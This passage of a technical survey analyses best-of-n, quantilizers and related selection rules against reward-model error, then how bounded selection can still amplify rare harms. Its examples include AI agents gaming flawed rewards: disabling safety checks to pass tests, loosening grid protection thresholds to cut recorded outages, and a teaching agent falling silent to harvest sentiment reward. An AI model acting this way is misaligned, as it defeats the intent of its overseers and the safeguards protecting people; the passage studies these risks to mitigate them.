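The best n is about 1/√δ − 1. For δ = 0.001 that is 31 samples, with a win rate of at least 93.8%. Since no policy can win more than 100% of comparisons, the regret against any p\* is at most 6.2 points, however poorly the base policy covers p\*. Better selection could therefore add little. But the guarantee exceeds the base policy's 50% only if δ is below 1/12, which means the score must order about 92% of random pairs correctly.

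### A penalty whose solution is the top fraction

Since nδ grows with n, best-of-n can still overoptimize. Sriraman and Block's second rule maximises

E_p[s] − b · X_M(p),

where b is at least the range of the scores. With a Lagrange multiplier t, as in the chi-squared calculation, each answer contributes

(s − t)w − b · max(w − M, 0).

Raising w gains s − t per unit up to M and s − t − b per unit beyond it. No score exceeds t by more than b, so the second amount is never positive and a ratio above M gains nothing. The solution is therefore w = M for scores above t and w = 0 for scores below it. The ratios must average 1, so the answers above t make up exactly 1/M of the base policy. This is top-fraction selection, which Taylor had derived from a bound on unknown costs. With a smaller b, the solution may instead put extra probability on the top-scoring answers.

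In practice the system picks at random among the best n/M of n draws (rounded up), as a quantilizer can. The score then overstates the win rate by at most Mδ, however large the pool. The regret is at most of order X_M + Mδ + 1/n, where the last term covers the error in locating the cut-off, so extra samples never weaken the guarantee. With δ = 0.001, M = 22, a large pool and no tied scores, the win rate is at least 95.5%. Sriraman and Block still expect best-of-n to remain dominant where this stability isn't required, because M needs tuning just as n does.

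The 1/n term understates the loss when scores are tied. Suppose an exact pass/fail score passes one answer in ten, and the system picks from the best 100 of 1,000. Some pools contain fewer than 100 passing answers, so the system returns a failing one about 3.8% of the time and loses 1.9 points of win rate. With such scores, the loss shrinks only as √(M/n).

Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared-penalised policy can have a regret in win rate any number of times larger than the top fraction's, even with the best b. The following case has the same form as theirs:

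| Answer | Base probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

Selecting from the top tenth returns the overrated answer 1% of the time, and its win rate is 1.0 point below that of always returning the good answer. The chi-squared policy gives more weight to answers with higher scores, so even at the best b it returns the overrated answer 9.2% of the time, and its win rate is 8.7 points below the same baseline. Best-of-n is 4.5 points below that baseline at its best n, 38.

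The chi-squared policy does badly here because of the scale of the scores. If the good answer scored 0.95 instead of 0.1, the ranking and the pairwise error would be the same, but the policy would lose only about 1.0 point. The root mean square error in the table is 0.55, which is too large for Huang and colleagues' guarantee to give a useful bound.

All these guarantees concern win rate against the base policy, whereas AlpacaEval's opponent is a different model. Sriraman and Block extend them to any opponent that gives no answer more than L times the probability p0 gives it, but the error term grows by a factor of L. L can be very large for long answers. If an opponent makes each token of a 200-token answer 10% more likely than p0 does, it makes the whole answer 190 million times as likely.

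### What a win rate leaves out

Win rate counts a loss the same whether the losing answer is disastrous or slightly clumsy. Suppose ordinary answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is exact for them. Once in 100,000 draws, the base policy writes an answer with a true reward of −10,000 and the highest score. The score then misorders only one pair in 50,000.

| Samples n | Win rate | Average true reward |
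|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.47 |
| 16 | 94.1% | −0.66 |
| 100 | 98.9% | −9.0 |
| 223 | 99.3% | −21.3 |

The win-rate guarantee is highest at 223 samples, while average true reward is highest at two. Top-fraction selection has the same problem, because its best guarantee is at M = 158, where true reward averages −14.8. If the disastrous answer had a true reward of −0.01, the pairwise error and all the win rates would be unchanged, but best-of-223 would have an average true reward of 0.99. Sriraman and Block prove that when rewards are unbounded, the regret in average reward can be arbitrarily large even if δ and X_M are both arbitrarily small.

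Their defence is that a numerical reward may mean little when the data contain only comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, start from the same limitation and conclude that developers should collect different data. Comparisons record correcting a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice as equal improvements, because nearly all annotators would prefer the improved answer in each case. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the most preferred model.

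They instead asked annotators how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer per pair. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of data, but the result shows that annotators' judgments of the size of the difference between answers are consistent enough to learn.

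Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility comparisons can lose when users differ. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and makes one noisy comparison whose reliability depends on the utility gap times a constant β. Even with unlimited users, every method has a case in which the best possible average utility is at least

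(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

times what the method achieves. At β = 5 this factor is about 2.5. For the rule that returns the answer with the highest win rate, the worst-case factor is at least about β when β is large, twice the general minimum.

The results on win rate and on average reward are nevertheless consistent, because they fix different measures of error. When mean squared error is fixed, rarer errors can be larger, so an answer four times as rare can be overrated by twice as much. Huang and colleagues' hard cases for best-of-n use this, and the matching limit is on the coverage coefficient. With pairwise error, rarer errors can't keep growing in this way, because each disagreement counts for at most 1. As with average absolute error, the matching limit is a cap on the largest density ratio, which n and M provide. If every answer is either right or wrong, a difference in win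 rate is exactly half the difference in average true reward, so it doesn't matter which an operator uses.

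## Estimating the right strength from data

The theorems so far assume facts about the reward error that an operator rarely has. An operator can easily collect scores, but cannot learn those facts from them. Suppose s = A + B, where A is a standard Gaussian and B is an independent power law with tail x⁻³. A could be the true reward and B the error, or the reverse. The scores have exactly the same distribution in both cases, and so does anything an operator could compute from them.

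The best strength, though, depends on which part of the score is the error. If B is the error, as in the earlier power-law example, true reward peaks at around 20 samples. If B is the true reward, it rises from 1.5 with one sample to about 13 with a thousand and 135 with a million, so the operator should draw as many samples as the budget allows. One careful rating of the highest-scoring of a thousand answers would almost certainly show which case holds. Without ratings, the operator has to assume something about where the errors lie.

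### Reading the curve from rated answers

Let g(u) be the average true reward of answers with score rank u. The winner's rank under best-of-n has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected true reward is

∫₀¹ g(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

An operator who has estimated g from a set of scored and rated answers can therefore calculate the whole curve of true reward against n. Khalaf and colleagues use this relationship to work out when each shape of curve occurs. Their conditions concern the slope of g at the two ends:

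| g at the lowest ranks | g at the highest ranks | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Rises throughout |
| Rising | Falling | Rises, then falls |
| Falling | Rising | Falls, then rises |
| Falling | Falling | Falls throughout |

The condition at the highest ranks is the useful one, because the winner's rank concentrates there when n is large. The condition at the lowest ranks describes the curve as n approaches zero, but n must be at least 1 in practice. Suppose g rises linearly from 0 at the lowest rank to 1 at rank 0.25, then falls linearly to 0 at the top. True reward rises and then falls as n increases, as the table predicts, but it peaks below n = 1, so going from one sample to two lowers it from 0.50 to 0.42. A more practical test is whether true reward correlates positively with score rank, because best-of-2 beats a single draw exactly when it does.

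Khalaf and colleagues also state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too broad, because their proof treats a function that changes with n as if it were fixed. Suppose true reward is 1 for score ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and between 0.999 and 0.99999, and 0 elsewhere. Expected true reward is then 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.94 at n = 5,000, and it falls toward zero as n grows further. The result holds if g has a single peak or a single dip, because the curve cannot cross any level more often than g does.

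Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point directly. It takes pairs of scores and true rewards, converts the scores to ranks and finds the n at which the slope of the curve is zero:

∫₀¹ g(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In their simplest example, g(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at rank 0.92. The equation gives n = 12.5, and 12 and 13 samples are equally good. On a scale where the best answers have a true reward of 1, expected true reward is 0.19 with one sample, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.32 with 80.

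For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune holds n fixed and adjusts the temperature. Lowering the temperature helps as long as higher-scoring answers in a pool tend to be truly better. This tendency is measured by the covariance between score and true quality under the current selection probabilities, averaged over pools. The best temperature is the one at which this covariance reaches zero. If g has several peaks, a search for a zero slope may stop at the wrong peak or at a dip. Plotting the whole curve from the same data avoids this and takes almost no extra computation.

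HedgeTune also works with Best-of-Poisson, a rule that Khalaf and colleagues introduce. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the highest-scoring of that many answers. The winner's rank u has density (1 + μu)exp(μ(u − 1)), which is very close to an exponential tilt of the ranks. At equal average rank, its KL divergence from the base policy exceeds the lowest possible value by at most 0.007 nats. The excess for ordinary best-of-n is also small, about 0.02 nats at n = 4 and 0.002 at n = 16. The main practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value, which allows selection milder than best-of-2. It approximates the usual KL-penalised policy only when the scores are spread evenly, because it ignores the distances between them.

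### How many ratings it takes

HedgeTune needs true rewards for a one-off calibration, and the number of ratings required depends on how hard the operator wants to select. If m rated answers are drawn from p0, the estimate for best-of-n is about as precise as one from m/C ratings of answers that best-of-n returned, where C is the coverage coefficient of best-of-n. If true reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 36 ratings without selection, about 300 for best-of-16 and about 4,600 for best-of-256.

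An operator can therefore reduce the number of ratings by rating only the top-scoring answer in each pool. Drawing 36 pools of 256 answers takes 9,216 draws but only 36 ratings. For smaller n, the operator can split the same pools into groups of n and rate the top-scoring answer in each group. These sample sizes are only enough to estimate an average. If the system returns a disastrous answer once in a thousand times, there is a 96% chance that none of the 36 rated answers will be disastrous.

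The ratings also contain errors. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use, and Wahi points out that a study's "true reward" is in practice another imperfect measurement. Errors unrelated to the score only add noise. But if the judge and the reward model used for selection both overrate padded answers, the estimated curve will keep rising after true reward has begun to fall, and the operator will select too hard.

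In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the relation between score and true reward among the top-scoring 5%. From about 50 samples upwards, soft best-of-n at its best temperature did about 10% better than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. When true reward rose and then fell as selection got stronger, all three rules could reach a good peak with the right setting. When the score was misleading from the start, it was best not to select at all. Khalaf and colleagues used true reward to find these settings, so the experiments show how much tuning can help but not how few ratings it would need.

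### Adapting to the scores of each prompt

A curve averaged over prompts may not suit any one of them, and few operators can afford ratings for every prompt. Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, sets the selection rule separately for each prompt from the scores alone. It rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that the chance of a score within x of the maximum is about x^(1/κ). A large κ means that many answers score near 1. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, the method estimates κ from the top K:

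κ̂ = average over i = 1, …, K of log[(1 − s₍K+1₎)/(1 − s₍i₎)].

This is the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails, applied to 1/(1 − s). Hsu and colleagues set K to about √n. They then choose an order α between 1 and 2 and return one of the n answers at random with these weights:

α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀)

weight = [1 + (α − 1)s/T]^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, the weights become the exponential ones of soft best-of-n. At α = 2 they are linear, 1 + s/T.

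Suppose n = 16, so K = 4, and the top five scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.80. Then κ̂ is 1.38, and with κ₀ = 0.1 the order is 1.93, which is almost linear. If the top five scores are instead 0.50, 0.48, 0.45, 0.44 and 0.40, κ̂ is 0.12 and the order is 1.55.

Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, and recommend caution in that case. But κ describes the scores, not the error, so the method would treat the two cases with A and B identically. Also, in most of the tests κ₀ is the median of κ̂ over the prompts, so the median prompt gets an order of 1.5 however accurate the reward model is.

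The theoretical argument for caution compares upper bounds on regret, which need not rank the rules correctly, and it contains an error. For large κ, Hsu and colleagues estimate that exponential weighting raises √C above 1 by 1/(4T²κ), which is 25/κ at T = 0.1. Their approximation keeps only the first two moments of 1 − s, but all the moments shrink at the same rate when κ is large, so the others cannot be ignored. The correct figure is about 1.1/κ. With this correction and a large pool, the bound at T = 0.1 is lower for exponential weights than for linear ones unless the root mean square error exceeds about 0.5. The bounds therefore give little reason to prefer linear weights when many scores are near the maximum.

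### Whether pessimism is too cautious

Hsu and colleagues present linear weighting as the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues and conclude from their tests that pessimism stops improving too early. However, Huang's rule has weights max(s − t, 0)/b, with a threshold t that rises as b falls. The linear rule has no such threshold. After rescaling, its density ratio is

w = (s + T)/(E_p0[s] + T).

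This matches Huang's rule with t = −T and b = E_p0[s] + T. So the linear rule covers only penalties b at least as large as the average score, whereas the theoretically recommended value is b = e/√C, or about 0.003 in the earlier example with C = 10 and e = 0.01. The linear rule's density ratio cannot exceed 1/E_p0[s].

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sharpest linear rule has a density ratio of 2s, the same as best-of-2. If they are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the density ratio never exceeds 1.2, and selection raises the average score only from 0.500 to 0.507. These figures stay the same even with a thousand sampled answers. (The paper's main text gives the weight as s/T, in which case T cancels and has no effect.) If the tests used the rule as printed, the early levelling-off results partly from leaving out the threshold and is not evidence against Huang's rule.

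Best-of-Tails has the same limitation at every order α above 1. With evenly spread scores, it can select no harder than best-of-α/(α − 1), which is best-of-3 when α is 1.5. This limit probably explains some of its stability in large pools.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of maths problems and on college mathematics and chemistry questions, using three base policies, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. True reward under best-of-n and soft best-of-n often fell in large pools, while Best-of-Tails usually avoided this drop and reached a higher peak than linear weighting. It beat all the alternatives for Mistral 7B with a Gemma reward model on competition maths, but only matched best-of-n for a Llama model on the college questions. These comparisons do not separate the benefit of adapting to each prompt from the benefit of using intermediate weights on every prompt. Hsu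 and colleagues acknowledge that the tail estimate is noisy below 50 samples and can be wrong when the distribution of scores has several peaks, and that the formula for α is a heuristic.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues correct the score itself by subtracting a penalty for novelty before applying best-of-n, because they expect a reward model to be least reliable on answers unlike those it has seen. To measure novelty, they train a small network on unlabeled answers from the base policy to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts well on familiar kinds of answers and badly on unusual ones, so they use its squared prediction error as the penalty.

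They trained the network on answers to GSM8K problems and then used it on two harder sets as well. The table lists accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Low novelty | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

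The penalty greatly reduced the damage from large pools. On the two harder sets, though, the system did best when it ignored the reward score and returned the answer that the novelty measure rated most familiar. Format may be one reason. In an example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model preferred a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it.

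The penalty's weight and design both affect accuracy. Yu and colleagues standardised the score and the penalty, then varied the penalty's share of the total on GSM8K. At n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with a share of 0.2, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. When the network predicted random features instead of the reward model's, accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. A larger network predicted the reward model's features more accurately but gave slightly worse results, apparently because it also predicted those of unusual answers well.

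Since the novelty measure uses no true rewards, it relies on the assumption that unfamiliar answers are the overrated ones. The supporting theorem also assumes this, because it treats the true reward and the score as linear functions of an answer's features and places all the error in directions that typical answers do not occupy. If the rare, high-scoring answers are truly excellent, as when B is the true reward, the same penalty discards them. Deciding how much weight to give the penalty also requires some answers with known true rewards, because the best weight differed between datasets. The combination did best on GSM8K, and the penalty alone did best on the two harder sets.

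Yu and colleagues, who share an author with Huang and colleagues, also call the chi-squared rule too conservative in practice. Their main results do not include it, so there is still no direct comparison of the two approaches. The approaches can also be combined, since a penalty that reduces the score's mean squared error improves every guarantee based on that error.

### Different errors, different settings

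Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied selection in simulated robot control. A model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted each sequence's outcome and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced one of three errors into the simulator: the predicted arm responded too weakly, it responded too strongly, or the predicted object positions were noisy. An accurate copy of the simulator supplied each sequence's true reward.

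Averaged over 60 tasks and all three errors, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8%. Safe completion fell in some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, it fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed the effect clearly, and it covers only 50 attempts per setting.

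They then kept n at 75 and tried soft best-of-n at four temperatures. The table shows the temperature they highlight for each error, as a fraction of the typical spread of scores among the candidates.

| Simulator error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 1/16 |
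| Response too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 1/8 |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 1/2 |

No single temperature was best on both measures for every error. The gains are also uncertain. With 600 attempts per setting, the difference between two completion rates has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and picking the best of four temperatures exaggerates the improvement. Two of the results with softened selection are higher than the 49.8% from hard selection with an accurate simulator. This may be chance, or the short-range score may predict task completion imperfectly even when the simulator is right.

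Khattar and colleagues also used true rewards to adjust the balance between safety and progress in the score. With soft selection among 75 candidates and an arm that responded too strongly, this raised safe completions on the hardest tasks near human hands from 34 to 43 of 50 attempts. They then fitted the balance on three tasks and tested it on the other 57, separately for an arm that responded too strongly and one that responded too weakly. Safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% with the first arm, and it fell with the second, where violations also increased.

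## Whether bounded selection is safe when the base policy can itself cause harm

Every limit on selection strength is relative to the base policy, p0. If p0 writes a harmful answer one time in a hundred, a rule that at most doubles any answer's probability can still return a harmful answer up to one time in fifty. Let h be the probability that p0 writes a harmful answer, such as a program with a concealed security hole. The bounds below hold for any fixed set of harmful answers, even if nobody could list or recognise them.

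### The worst case under each limit

Let a be the probability of harm after selection. If we sort answers into just two groups, harmful and harmless, the selected policy and the base policy become two biased coins that land on "harm" with probabilities a and h. Merging answers into groups never increases the divergence between two policies, so the coins must satisfy any limit that the policies satisfy. The worst cases follow:

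- For best-of-n, a ≤ 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, the chance that the pool contains a harmful answer.
- For top-1/M selection, a ≤ M h, by the quantilizer bound.
- The chi-squared divergence between the coins is (a − h)²/(h(1 − h)). If the coverage coefficient is at most C, this is at most C − 1, so a ≤ h + √((C − 1)h(1 − h)).
- With a KL budget of B nats, a is at most the value above h that solves a log(a/h) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − h)) = B.

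The table gives these values for n = M = C = 16 and a KL budget of log 16, or 2.77 nats.

| Base probability of harm | Best-of-16 | Top 1/16 | C = 16 | KL = log 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 16% | 40% | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 3.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0016% | 0.0016% | 0.39% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000016% | 0.000016% | 0.039% | 18% |

The top-1/16 rule has a coverage coefficient of 16 and a KL divergence of log 16, so the last three columns show limits of the same nominal strength. The limits differ most in how much a safer base policy helps. From the second row to the fourth, harm becomes 10,000 times rarer under the base policy, and the worst case falls by a factor of 10,000 under a cap on the density ratio, by a factor of 100 under a cap on the coverage coefficient, and by only half under the KL budget.

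An operator could get the same 0.16% guarantee, with h at 1 in 10,000, by tightening the coverage coefficient to 1.02 or the KL budget to 0.003 nats. If true reward is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy within those limits can raise its average by more than 0.15σ or 0.08σ, respectively. Best-of-16 can raise it by 1.77σ if the score is accurate on harmless answers. A cap on the density ratio therefore sacrifices far less reward for the same guarantee against rare harm.

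### When selection raises harm and when it lowers it

Each worst case requires a score that favours harmful answers. For best-of-n, harmful answers must outscore all others, while for top-fraction selection they only have to clear the cut-off. The other two limits reach their worst cases if harmful answers score 1 and all others score 0. For h = 1 in 10,000, the chi-squared-penalised policy then returns a harmful answer 3.9% of the time at b = 0.0026, and the exponentially tilted policy 37% of the time at T = 0.115.

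If harm is unrelated to score, the probability of a harmful answer stays at h under any of these rules. In general, if a fraction f of the harmful answers clears the cut-off, top-1/M selection returns a harmful answer with probability M f h. With M = 16, selection lowers harm when fewer than one in sixteen harmful answers clear the cut-off, and removes it when none do.

Best-of-n has no sharp cut-off. Best-of-16 multiplies the probability of an answer with score rank u by 16u¹⁵, which is above 1 for ranks higher than 0.83. Taking more samples can therefore first raise harm and then lower it. If all the harmful answers have ranks near 0.9, they are 3.9 times as common with ten samples as under the base policy, 3.3 times as common with sixteen, and one-twelfth as common with 64.

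A low h is not evidence that f is low. Some harmful answers may score well because of what makes them harmful, like a program that passes its tests by disabling a safety check. Measuring f directly requires a collection of harmful answers. If 1 in 10,000 answers from p0 is harmful, finding fifty takes about half a million draws, and someone has to recognise the harmful ones.

### Many decisions and long plans

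Risk adds up over separate decisions. If each of K independent answers is harmful with probability a, at least one is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − a)ᴷ. In the worst case of a = 0.16%, this is 1.6% for ten answers and 80% for a thousand, compared with 0.1% and 9.5% for the base policy alone. Keeping the risk below 1% over a million answers with M = 16 would require h to be below about one in 1.6 billion.

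Long plans are a greater risk when harm comes from a combination of steps, as in the earlier trading example. Suppose an agent carries out a five-step plan, and at each step p0 switches off a safeguard 10% of the time. Harm follows only if all five safeguards are off, which happens once in 100,000 plans. Now suppose the system chooses from the top quarter of actions at each step, using a score that rewards speed and so favours switching safeguards off. Each safeguard is then off 40% of the time, and all five are off in about 1% of plans, which makes harm 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely. Choosing from the top quarter of complete plans would have raised the probability of harm to at most 4 in 100,000.

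If the ratio at each step can be as high as M, it can reach Mᴷ over K steps. Guaranteeing a ratio of at most 16 over a hundred steps therefore requires a limit of about 1.03 at each step, which leaves almost no room for selection. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where quantilizers do badly. For tasks with many steps, Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, treats an agent's complete policy as the action, so the limit applies to the whole policy.

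Selecting among whole plans has two drawbacks. The system has to score each plan before carrying it out, usually with a simulation or a forecast, and any mistakes in that prediction become part of the reward error. It also gains far less than stepwise selection from the same number of draws, as in the earlier example of 100-symbol answers. Stepwise selection gains more because its effects multiply across steps, which also makes it dangerous.

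### Whether ordinary answers are good enough to start from

Suppose 90% of the base policy's answers are mediocre, 9.9% are good and 0.1% are harmful. The harmful ones score highest and the mediocre ones lowest.

| M | Mediocre | Good | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 100 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A quantilizer returns mostly mediocre answers when M is small and only harmful ones when M is very large. Whether there is a useful range in between depends on the base policy. If g and h are the base probabilities of good and harmful answers, the quantilizer stops returning mediocre answers when M reaches 1/(g + h), and a fraction h/(g + h) of the answers it returns are then harmful. If the base policy produces no good answers, raising M only adds harm. The fault then lies with the score or the task,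 and no choice of M can fix it.

One alternative is to pick at random among answers that score within, say, 10% of the maximum. This avoids mediocre answers even when good ones are rare, but it no longer caps the density ratio. In the example, if harmful answers score 1 and good ones 0.8, it returns only harmful answers.

A more promising remedy is to change the task so that safe solutions are common. The operator could ask for one simple object, supply the parts and tools, and give no extra score for anything beyond success. Many ordinary ways of doing the job would then tie for the top score, and selection could not narrow the choice among them any further. The operator still has to predict correctly that a safe solution is easy to find.

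Carey's version of the quantilizer bound covers a base policy whose hidden harms are partly offset by hidden benefits. It splits true performance into the score and a hidden remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages at least −k under the base policy. If it can never exceed c, its average under top-1/M selection is at least

−M k − (M − 1)c.

The quantity c minus the remainder is never negative and averages at most c + k, so selection can raise that average to at most M(c + k). With c = 0, this is the ordinary quantilizer bound. With k = 0.01 and M = 10, allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 (c = 1) lowers the guarantee from −0.1 to −9.1.

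In one of MIRI's examples, a system told to reduce cancer rates could do so by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. Limiting selection gives little protection against this strategy unless the base policy rarely produces it.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a more favourable starting point, a set of policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. They call such behaviour useless but benign. In their example of a coding agent for an electricity grid, an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. But a very capable agent might reduce the number of recorded outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns.

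Their third theorem concerns KL-penalised selection that starts from the best of these uninformed policies, when some of them do better than others in the true environment. However small the limit on how much information a score can carry about true reward, some score within that limit improves on the starting point at some selection strength. The proof uses a score equal to a scaled-down true reward plus independent noise. As selection begins, average true reward rises at a rate proportional to the variance of true reward among the starting policies, much as the covariance determined the benefit of mild chi-squared selection.

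This supports mild selection over none, but only to a limited extent. The theorem proves that a suitable score and strength exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find the strength for a score the operator already has. It also concerns average reward, which a rare harm may barely change. And a language model trained on human text is already informed enough to write malicious code, so its harmlessness needs separate evidence.

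### A base policy that imitates a trusted one

Operators may hope to get that evidence by training p0 to imitate people they trust. Carey tried this on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, training networks to copy only the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In a pinball game, for example, the score left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, these networks did better than reinforcement learning on the score alone, which exploited the flaws. They clearly beat plain imitation only on a hopping robot, when copying the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on pinball, the only task where the quantilizer bound applied. The bound applies to the exact top fraction, which a network trained on a few dozen of the 380 recorded games only approximates.

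*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to the base policy p0 does not guarantee staying close to the trusted people it imitates. Suppose those people never take a certain harmful action, but p0 takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence of the trusted policy from p0, which training tries to minimise, is then only 0.005 nats. Best-of-16 can raise that 0.5% to 7.7%. Even without selection, the divergence of p0 from the trusted policy is infinite, because p0 does something the trusted people never do.

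More data helps in familiar situations. A simple Bayesian learner that starts by treating every frequency of the harmful action as equally likely gives that action a probability of 1/(N + 2) after N demonstrations without it. In a situation unlike any in the data, N is effectively zero, and a careful imitator has to allow for behaviour it has never seen.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. The argument goes as follows:

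- Take any hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave, and pick an event that has never happened.
- A second hypothesis makes the same predictions until that event, then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the reward. Its program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which covers the event, the reward and the switch.
- Both hypotheses fit all the data equally well, so no amount of data collected before the event changes their relative weight.
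- When the event occurs, the imitator gives the switch a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ). A policy that makes the switch pays about Δ bits of KL divergence once, however long it then continues.

Collecting more demonstrations raises the necessary Δ extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. If near-optimal pursuit of a flawed reward is dangerous, a KL limit must be very tight to prevent it.

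The type of limit matters again. With Δ = 20, the switch has a base probability of about one in a million, and a policy that always makes it has a KL divergence of 14 nats from the base policy. A KL limit of log 16 allows the policy to make the switch about 24% of the time, while a cap of 16 on the density ratio of the whole plan allows it at most 0.0015% of the time. Cohen and colleagues also show that a limit on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes, would be worse than a KL limit, because a limit of δ allows a harm probability of h + δ however small h is, even when p0 is the trusted policy itself.

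Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. A trained agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The researchers capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted continued silence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less reliably.

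An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, silence did not become less frequent, and with 20 nats it became more frequent. They conclude that developers should track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

The experiment confirms that an agent can steer an imitation into simple behaviour that the people it imitates would hardly ever show, while diverging little from the imitation. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple. The divergence budgets were also large by the standards of sampling, since best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats and 1.3 billion to reach 20.

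### A more cautious base policy

Cohen and colleagues respond to their own result by changing the imitator. Their pessimistic imitator keeps every plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns it. Suppose two hypotheses remain. One assigns 70% to action A, 30% to action B and 0% to a harmful action, and the other assigns them 50%, 49% and 1%. The pessimistic imitator assigns 50%, 30% and 0%. These sum to 80%, so it asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

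If the true description of the demonstrators is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the demonstrators. Density-ratio limits carry over too, so a policy that never exceeds M times the imitator's probabilities causes harm at most M times as often as the demonstrators, and never causes a harm that they never cause. If the true description had some weight at the start, the imitator's plausibility threshold can be set so that the description stays among the plausible hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

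The help requests become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But their probability could still fall almost as slowly as one over the cube root of time, so a long-running system could need human help indefinitely. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all its members might miss the same hypothesis.

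### Declining to answer

Abstention also helps when an operator has several models and trusts most of them without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all k).

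The algorithm tries up to R times and declines to answer if every try fails. With three models and s = 2, it accepts an answer to which the models give probabilities of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 about 83% of the time. If one model gives a planted answer a probability of 0.5 and the other two each give it one in a million, the algorithm accepts it about six times in a million.

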